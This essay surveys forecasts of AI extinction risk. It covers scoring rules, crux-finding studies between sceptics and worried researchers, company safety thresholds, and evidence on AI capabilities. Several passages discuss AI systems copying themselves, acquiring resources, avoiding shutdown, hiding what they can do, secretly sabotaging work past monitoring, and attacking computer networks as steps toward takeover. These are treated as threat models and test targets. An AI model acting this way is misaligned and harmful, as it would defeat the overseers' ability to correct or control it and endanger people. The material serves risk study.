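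They also doubt that forecasters with good records on elections or wars deserve trust here, because the usual scoring rules hardly punish mistakes about rare events. Under one common rule, giving probability *p* to an event whose true probability is *q* adds this much to the average penalty that an accurate forecaster would pay:

(*p* − *q*)².

A forecaster who says 10% when the truth is 1% is wrong by a factor of ten, but the error adds only 0.0081 to their expected Brier score, where lower is better. Saying 50% when the truth is 70% is a much smaller error in proportion, but it adds 0.04, about five times as much. People can therefore earn excellent scores while exaggerating or understating every small risk tenfold.

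Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, and that "experts feel that the risk is 10%" is not such a reason.

One reply is that a government can't avoid judging the risk. If it allows companies to train more powerful systems, it is acting as though the danger is acceptable, even if no official writes down a number. Carlsmith similarly says that our actions often express "bets" about the future. He thinks rough figures are better than a phrase like "significant risk", which can mean almost anything. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complains that many people in AI scoff at discussing p(doom), and that few want to discuss the probability of lesser catastrophes either.

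The criticism also applies to low estimates. If nobody has a method that can support an estimate of 10%, nobody has one that can support 0.38% either, and a government that used the lower figure to justify doing nothing would be making the same mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they object to basing policy on any such estimate.

I trust the figures for separate links more than the totals, because people can check some of them. For example, forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year can publicly turn out wrong, as the tournament showed.

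 The totals also include links that nobody has any record of predicting, such as whether survivors would recover.

The overall probability hardly matters for many decisions. Requiring companies to report serious incidents costs so little that it would be worth doing whether the probability is 0.38% or 10%. A worldwide halt to AI development would cost so much that the decision could depend on the probability. Kokotajlo's 65% would easily justify a halt and Thorstad's 0.00002% probably would not, so a legislator would have to ask why they disagree about how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain the damage.

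## Which intermediate claims would change a sceptic's mind

Kokotajlo and Thorstad could argue for years about how hard it is to build safe AI unless each names a result that would change his mind. An intermediate claim is one step in the argument for extinction risk that people can check before any catastrophe happens, such as the claim that an AI model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there. An intermediate claim is also a crux if checking it would bring two people who disagree closer together.

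### What a useful claim needs

The intermediate claim "AI agents will become dangerously autonomous" is too vague to check, because two people could watch the same agent for a year and still disagree about whether it had come true. They need a defined measure, such as whether an agent earns money, rents a server with it and copies itself there without help. They also need a deadline, because without one the prediction can never be shown to be wrong. Someone other than the person making the claim must be able to check it, which is difficult when only the company that built a model can run the test.

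The two sides should also agree beforehand on what each result would mean, which nobody did before the Kuwait oil fires. Finally, the result has to be more likely under one view than the other, or it won't be evidence for either.

A precise definition sometimes gives an answer that feels wrong. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* explains that this didn't count, because Anthropic had already released the models. Sticking to the definition matters because if the forecasters could decide afterwards what counted, each of them could claim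 to have been right.

### How far one observation should move people

Suppose that some observation has a 50% chance of turning up by 2030 if an AI catastrophe is coming, and a 10% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% then sees it. Of 1,000 worlds like ours, she thinks 20 are heading for catastrophe, and the observation turns up in 10 of those. It also turns up in 98 of the 980 safe ones. Her new estimate should be

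10 ÷ (10 + 98) ≈ 9%.

If 2030 passes without the observation, a worried person who started at 20% should become less worried. He thinks 200 of the 1,000 worlds are heading for catastrophe, and 100 of those would have shown nothing by then. So would 720 of the 800 safe ones, which gives

100 ÷ (100 + 720) ≈ 12%.

A large change in either person's estimate doesn't necessarily bring the two closer together. If the observation turns up, the sceptic's estimate more than quadruples, but the worried person's rises to 56%, so the gap between them grows from 18 percentage points to 46. If it doesn't turn up, the worried person's estimate falls by two-fifths and the sceptic's drops to 1%, so the gap shrinks to 11 points.

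Both have reasoned correctly, but they would need more evidence to agree. Three independent observations of this strength would raise the sceptic's estimate to 72% and the worried person's to 97%. If none of the three appeared, the worried person's estimate would fall to about 4%.

### Sceptics and worried experts work together

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 22 people to look for cruxes of this kind. Its earlier forecasting tournament had drawn complaints about shallow discussion, so this time it chose a small group and gave them eight weeks. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project.

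The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts on subjects such as AI. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the field, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side and had to summarise that person's view before the two looked for cruxes. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

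They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. For this project, a catastrophe counted as existential if it caused human extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% |

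Little of even this small movement came from the discussions. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said it was because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4, which was released just before the project began.

When the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the worried group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%. The groups therefore disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

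### The best crux and the useless ones

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The researchers turned the most promising into 33 questions that took participants about ten minutes each and four that took about an hour each. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely existential catastrophe would be if the event happened. The researchers could then calculate how much learning the answer to each question would change participants' views on average, giving less weight to events participants thought unlikely.

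The question that did most to reduce disagreement was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that the most advanced AI models could, outside a test, acquire resources, avoid being switched off, and work out how to copy themselves. The median sceptic would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if this happened, but gave it only a 1% chance.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael. Blake, a sceptic, put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%. If evaluators found all three abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake only to 0.22%, so they would disagree more. If the deadline passed without such a finding, Yael would drop to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Both thought the second outcome more likely, so they could expect the gap to shrink on average, but only by about one percentage point,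 or 5%.

Their figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake, compared with 5 in the example above. So a typical pair would treat the best crux in the project as quite weak evidence. One sceptic said he wouldn't be very alarmed because a model might have the three abilities "but only barely" and might never use them to harm anyone, and because the discovery would probably make people work harder on safety. Some of the worried participants said they would be slightly reassured, because the testers would have caught the danger in time.

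The term "autonomous replication" is also vague. It could mean that a model copies itself to a rented server, or that it breaks into a secure data centre and runs there in secret, which is much harder. The escapes from test environments in 2026 don't settle the question on their own, because it requires an evaluator to find all three abilities.

Several popular topics did not work as cruxes. The median participant in either group would not change their estimate at all if the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, if AI systems wrote top-ten phone apps and published academic review articles by themselves, or if the US government required companies to test their models before release. Arguing about economic growth probably won't settle disagreements about AI risk, at least at this level of growth.

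Some events would greatly change one group's estimates but not the other's. If, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a theoretical solution, the worried participants' median would fall from 25% to 2%, while the typical sceptic's estimate would stay the same. Both groups gave such an agreement a 5% chance. The sceptics would respond more to two separate events in which AI killed large and increasing numbers of people, which would raise their median from 0.1% to 1.3%.

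Both groups also said they would learn a lot if people like them changed their minds. For the sceptics, this meant the median superforecaster giving extinction at least a 5% chance, and for the worried group, three of five named alignment researchers halving their estimates. This is reasonable, since a respected colleague who changes her mind has probably seen something new, but somebody still has to find out what would change the colleague's mind.

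### Why most of the disagreement survived

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main explanation. When the sceptics and the worried group listed the best arguments on each side at the end of the project, each group's list of the other's arguments closely matched the other's own list. A few participants still felt misunderstood, though, and people can repeat an argument without appreciating its strength.

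Part of the reason is that a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% therefore can't consistently believe that she has more than a 10% chance of soon putting it above 1%, because the average would then be more than 0.1%. People who are very confident of either doom or safety can't expect anything to change their estimates much, although they can still be surprised.

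The groups also disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The worried group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Yet nearly everyone expected AI to beat people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (the median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the worried group). The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause something terrible within the next thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Many of the sceptics were therefore sceptical mainly about this century, and tests in 2030 can't show what AI will do centuries later.

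The two groups' timetables reflected different ideas about what counts as evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted any forecast built from several steps of theory. The worried group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both patterns are real, but neither group could show which one AI would follow. A demonstration would persuade the sceptics, but the worried group feared that the only fully convincing one would come too late.

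The researchers chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so the results don't show how a typical sceptic thinks. Participants also only said how they would react, and people are not always good at predicting their own reactions. Nobody knows yet whether Blake will stay near 0.2% if METR announces that a model can copy itself and avoid shutdown.

### Better questions from interviews

The institute also sought cruxes from experts one at a time. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person for an event with at least a 10% chance of happening that would significantly change their estimate of extinction by 2100. The researchers could then suppose that the event had happened and ask what would change the estimate next, so the answers formed a branching tree.

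The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight forecasters then rated them, and the researchers compared 13 of them with ten popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than any of the ten. Among questions with answers due by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average.

The most informative question was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale and people would respond ineffectively. It scored 6.3%, where 100% would mean learning for certain whether AI was going to wipe out humanity. One of the most popular questions on the websites, whether a computer could pass for human in conversation, scored 0.27%.

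The second-best question makes a vague fear checkable. It turns "AI takes away our power over our own lives" into a list of events, any of which would count if it happened by 2030. In one, AI systems freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for more than a year. In another, they prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

The comparison had only eight raters, who were rather sceptical superforecasters, so the scores mainly show what would inform people like them. The experts cared more about whether anyone had succeeded in aligning advanced AI. Both groups found questions about concrete harm informative, so those questions are a better place to look for shared cruxes than either side's favourite theory.

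### What the institute's panel has learned since

Since 2025 the institute has regularly surveyed a larger panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and asked them to imagine two futures. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

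| Median expert's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The speed of progress is a strong crux for these experts. Learning in 2030 that it had been rapid would leave them five times as worried about the rest of the century as learning that it had been slow. This is compatible with the 2023 project, where 4% economic growth and AI-written apps would not have moved the median participant in either group, because the rapid future involves far more than 4% growth and killing a tenth of humanity is a much lower bar than extinction. For the worried group in 2023, the most informative question was whether growth would exceed 15% in some year before 2070.

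The panel has already had some evidence about speed. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert up to 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that before the survey closed, METR, which measures this, found 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most.

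If the panel's experts meant what they said about the two futures, results like these should worry them more. But earlier surveys suggest their views may change slowly. Experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in summer 2025 and again nine months later, and 74% of them stayed within a point of their first answer.

The same panel forecast an event that would be shocking but not very informative. The median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an incident that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, and the median superforecaster said 70%. An AI-driven crash or power failure on that scale would lead the news for weeks, but people who think extinction very unlikely mostly expect such an incident too, so it shouldn't change their minds much. The way it happened might change their minds, for instance if the system had hidden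 what it was doing.

AI systems may soon make it easier to search for cruxes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which several leading models forecast catastrophes every week, including how the forecasts would change if AI advanced faster or slower. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but lists "if this happens, how likely is that?" as one of the remaining challenges. Cruxes depend on these conditional questions, which are also harder to score because a conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition is met.

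### Thresholds and safety cases

AI companies have made some checkable claims by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they say in advance will trigger stronger safeguards. Ideally, a company says that if a model scores above a certain level on a test of dangerous knowledge, it won't release the model until its defences pass another test. Outsiders could then check both results.

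Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' published safety policies on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only due to the field's youth.

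Few of the thresholds are measurable in the way a sceptic would want. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds depended on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a test for what they meant. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Their plans for loss of control were especially thin and mostly described research they hoped to do. The scores are for written promises, and a company might behave better or worse than its policy.

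At least two companies have announced that a model might have crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Two months later OpenAI applied its stronger biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. These precautions show that the companies could no longer use their tests to rule out the risk, which is some evidence for the capability link, but they don't show that anybody could have built a weapon.

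Companies have also changed their rules around the time those rules began to matter. About a week before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that the release would trigger to exclude theft by some of its own employees. A month earlier, OpenAI had reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its firm promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, arguing that pausing alone would achieve little while competitors carried on.

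There may be good reasons for such changes, since a threshold written before anybody understood the models could easily be wrong. But Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Without a published record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is fixing a mistake or backing away from a commitment. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own policy, which makes these commitments somewhat more binding but also gives cautious companies a reason to promise less.

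A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues list three usual kinds. A company can argue that the model cannot do serious harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it is unlikely to try.

The claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability is the easiest to check, because outside testers can look for it. But that claim stops working once models improve, and a model might hide what it can do. Testers can check the claim that safeguards would prevent harm by attacking the safeguards. The claim that a model would behave safely of its own accord would reassure worried researchers most, but it is the hardest to establish because it requires evidence about what the model would do in situations nobody has tested. A sceptic and a worried researcher could both learn a lot from a good safety case if the company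 published it before release and let somebody independent try to find flaws in it.

### Rewriting one vague sentence

The claim that "AI could escape our control and kill us" leaves out which AI, what it would escape from, and how many of us it would kill. One way to make it more specific is to divide the danger into a hazard, an event and a consequence, as *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* does. In this case, the hazard is a model that can operate without its developer's permission, the event is people's failure to stop it, and the consequence is the death of every human. The table breaks these into the six links.

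| Link | Checkable claim | Date | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | An independent evaluator concludes that a leading model can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside a test. | End of 2030 | One model does all three in a realistic trial with normal security switched on. | New models keep failing at least one of the three, even when evaluators train them to succeed. |
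| Deployment with real access | A large power grid, payment system or weapons system lets AI agents take high-risk actions without a person's approval. | End of 2028 | Inspectors find such a system in routine use. | Inspectors find that a person approves every such action and can disconnect the agent. |
| Harmful aims | A developer tries to disable a model that cost at least $10 million because it sought power nobody had given it. | End of 2030 | The behaviour returns after researchers reword the instructions and retrain the model. | Clearer instructions end the behaviour, or outside inspectors find no case. |
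| Failure of oversight | When outside testers get AI agents to sabotage their work secretly, the developer's monitoring misses more than one attempt in ten. | End of 2027, then yearly | Monitoring misses more attempts as models improve. | Monitoring catches nearly all attempts, even by much more capable models. |
| Physical means | A panel of biologists, engineers and superforecasters gives a chance above 90% that technology able to kill everyone will exist by 2100. | Start of 2030 | The panel finds a method that would reach isolated communities and that an AI could carry out without human workers. | The panel finds an obstacle that blocks every method it knows of. |
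| Failure of recovery | In a realistic drill, a region that loses its computer networks can't restore power, water and food supplies within 90 days. | End of 2029 | Regions keep failing after they have had time to prepare. | Regions recover, and still do so when organisers make the drill harder. |

The claims about capability, harmful aims and physical means are adapted from questions that Rosenberg and colleagues used. The limits in the other rows, such as one attempt in ten and 90 days, are starting points that the two sides could change, but only before the first test.

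They would also have to write down how likely each result is on each view, which might show that a row is less useful than it looks. Suppose both sides gave a 90% chance to AI agents running a payment system without approval by 2028. The claim would still describe a necessary link, but neither side would have reason to change its view whether or not the claim came true, because both had given each result the same chance.

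Different sceptics would care about different rows. Thorstad, who gave very low probabilities to safe systems being much harder to build and to humanity losing control, should look mainly at the rows on harmful aims and oversight. Someone persuaded by RAND's argument about scattered survivors would learn more from the panel on physical means. A sceptic who thinks current AI is mostly hype would start with capability, and should say in advance whether a positive result would worry her or only lead her to object to the next row instead.

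The recovery row provides the weakest evidence. A region that restores its water supply during a drill can still get help from the rest of the world if something goes wrong, but survivors of a global catastrophe could not. A failed drill would show that the region was badly prepared, but not that survivors could never rebuild.

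## Evidence on what AI systems can do

Evidence about capability goes out of date faster than evidence about the other five links. A test that no AI system could pass in 2025 may be useless a year later because every leading model passes it. An opinion of AI based on the first version of ChatGPT probably needs revising. But some of the abilities an AI would need to kill everyone have improved much less than others.

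### Tasks that take a week

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast how long a software task the best AI could finish by the end of the year. Her middle estimate was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her software forecasts already felt much too conservative.

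The hours measure how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks against the clock. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each, and fits a curve to the results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t).

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person time t, and a and b are the numbers that best fit the results. The agent's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p equals one half. An agent with a 12-hour time horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert 12 hours, and it usually finishes several times faster than the expert.

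When Cotra made her forecast, the best model METR had measured was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of about five hours. Its successor, released two and a half months after it, reached about 12 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, gives METR's latest results, which include much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold every year. If a working week is 40 hours, the result is at the upper end of Cotra's range. The comparison is rough because METR had changed the tasks, but her middle estimate was clearly too low.

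In an outside check of METR's statistics, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they found that among tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones are hardly more difficult for an AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold step.

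For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human timings and relied on an expert's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves are less certain than their growth rate, because a systematic error could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 40 hours into 17 or 92.

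Longer tasks are also expensive to test. In May METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* works out what it would take to have two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks:

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours

of specialists' time, which could easily cost more than a million dollars.

The most important limit is the kind of task tested. METR's original tasks were mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and a program could score the answers. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models had to score philosophical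 arguments, and they did worse than people.

The likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can immediately check whether the model has succeeded. That works for code and mathematics, but not for choosing a research direction. It wouldn't work for a plan to take over the world either, since no model can practise a takeover thousands of times. However, some steps in such a plan are easy to check, such as breaking into a computer.

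### Freelance projects and office work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tests AI agents on work closer to ordinary employment. The agents attempt real projects that clients paid freelancers to do, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's result is at least as good as the human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3%, compared with about 21% for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

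A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is strong evidence against the view that AI is good only at exam questions. But a client who gave every project to Fable 5.2 would still have to reject nearly six in ten, and would need someone who could tell which ones. Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained, whereas employees spend much of the week finding out what a colleague meant or remembering why the last attempt failed.

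Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where she works. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability.

The sceptical case is strongest in Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their own staff use AI, and Naam compared these with the task lengths that benchmark scores would predict. At 80% reliability, the predictions for the same models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. On 1 September, by his reconstruction, the best models should have managed tasks of 26.7 hours. He calculates that this was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which puts the internal figure at about

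26.7 × 60 ÷ 133 ≈ 12 minutes.

Naam reached the 26.7 hours by converting scores on Epoch AI's index into task lengths, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. He also discusses the objection that some of the real tasks were impossible. If a quarter of the requests in an office can't be carried out as written, no person or AI can complete 80% of them. But a factor of 33 is a large gap for these two problems to explain, and METR's own work also suggests that there is a gap. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, the people who maintain software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the automatic tests.

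A sceptic can reasonably conclude that a "one-week" AI can't replace an employee for a week. Naam's data are weaker evidence that AI isn't improving quickly, because they cover only a few months and two companies. They also describe average usefulness, whereas a dangerous system might need to excel at only a few things.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Coxon said in September that recursive self-improvement could begin within a year or two. Researchers can look for early signs of it by checking whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI caused the speedup.

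In the most direct study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. METR had unusual access to the company's private data. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, but readers can't check how well the evidence supports them. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

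Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this makes each researcher more than twice as productive. His estimate depends heavily on those assumptions, since the number of good ideas may not grow as fast as the amount of code.

In November OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. During pretraining a model learns to predict text, and researchers can measure how well it does so on text it has never seen. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published this measure for OpenAI's models and argued that companies should use it to set shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. The measure is called log-perplexity, or loss:

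loss = −(average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment of text that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as researchers usually do, the probability its models assign to the right answer used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. At the new rate, the loss falls more in six months than it did in 2023, 2024 and 2025 combined.

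There are several reasons not to read this as a sevenfold increase in the speed of AI progress. The loss doesn't measure anything a model learns in later training. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a test of capability (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, though they came out almost three years apart. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small.

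Broader indexes of AI ability, which combine many tests, don't show the same sudden break. According to a Swedish report, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR's researchers hypothesised on 5 December that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Anthropic's chief science officer had published his company's loss curve the day before. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit on AI development.

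Ordinary human research may also explain the drop in OpenAI's loss. A LessWrong contributor, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed for two years to make pretraining larger. When it succeeded in about March 2026, it got the benefit of two years of human research at once, and it had plenty of unused computing power. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up this backlog of research, whereas if AI is driving the improvement, the fast decline should continue or get steeper. OpenAI could settle much of the argument by publishing the same figures at the end of 2027.

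An earlier speed-up was also uneven. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time models began to reason at length before answering. Progress stayed steady on the fourth, which gave models only five attempts and no outside tools. Companies hadn't been training their models for those conditions.

### Whether an intelligence explosion follows

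AI can speed up AI research without setting off an explosion. Each improvement makes the researchers faster, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next doubling needs 1.2 times as much research. It will then take

1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten months and the third about eight, and an endless series of them would fit into

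1 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 5 years.

In reality some physical limit would stop the series, but AI might be far beyond human ability by then. If the two numbers are swapped, each doubling takes 1.25 times as long as the last, and progress slows even though AI does more and more of the work.

Nobody has measured either number well. After reading METR's study of Anthropic, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it. Naam thinks the data from inside OpenAI and Google point to much slower progress. They disagree partly about how much AI research depends on judgement. Models are very good at making a program run faster, which a computer can check in seconds. If AI research consists mostly of problems like that, Mowshowitz is probably right. But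 if it depends on deciding which experiment is worth a month of an expensive data centre's time, the models' failure to design one useful test for METR matters more than their speed at coding.

That makes METR's judgement tasks a good test of the disagreement between Naam and Mowshowitz. If models start to match people on these tasks during 2027, Naam would lose his best reason for expecting slow progress. If models still fail them while their coding keeps improving, Mowshowitz should expect a bottleneck after all.

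### Biology on paper and in the laboratory

AI overtook experts on written biology tests some time ago. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) gave AI models and expert virologists difficult questions about practical laboratory work. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities.

Uplift trials test people instead of models. Researchers randomly give some participants an AI system and let the rest use only the internet. In 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a paper-based trial in which participants drafted plans. Those with the model averaged 63% and those without it averaged 25%, according to the model's system card.

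*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025, attempting tasks that resemble the stages of work with a virus. About four people in the group with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with about five in the group without it (6.6%), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices complete them. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.6.

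All three results can be correct. A written test checks only the model's answers, and a beginner in a laboratory trial still has to put them to use. Beginners don't always know what to ask, and may not notice for days that a sample has gone wrong. They also need manual skill, which comes from practice rather than reading. A mostly correct plan can earn partial credit on a written test but may produce nothing in the laboratory. When very few people in either group finish, a trial of this size can also easily miss a moderate benefit.

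The laboratory trial is the most reassuring of the three for someone worried about a lone amateur. It provides little evidence about trained biologists, who already have the manual skills and might gain more from expert advice. It is also a poor guide to today's models. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the summer of the trial, and METR measured its time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. By the time the trial's results came out in February 2026, the best model had reached about 12 hours. A good laboratory trial takes months, so its results will usually describe models that companies have already replaced.

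### Breaking into computers

In computer security, a model can practise on simulated systems and learn immediately whether an attack has worked. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level security tasks, up from roughly one in ten in early 2024.

The institute also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's model completed a 32-step attack on one of these networks in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The network had no security staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show that the model could successfully attack a well-defended company.

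Since then, some tests have stopped being informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of computer hacking. A perfect score shows that the model can do everything on the test, but not how much more it can do.

The claim that AI can hack at an expert level now has the best support of any capability claim, and the Hugging Face attack showed this ability outside the laboratory. Hacking matters to extinction risk mostly because an AI could use it to obtain money, computers and access. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, so an increase in the models' skill doesn't necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

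### Robots and an economy without people

To meet RAND's requirement that an AI can keep operating without people, machines would have to do every kind of physical work, including building and repairing other machines.

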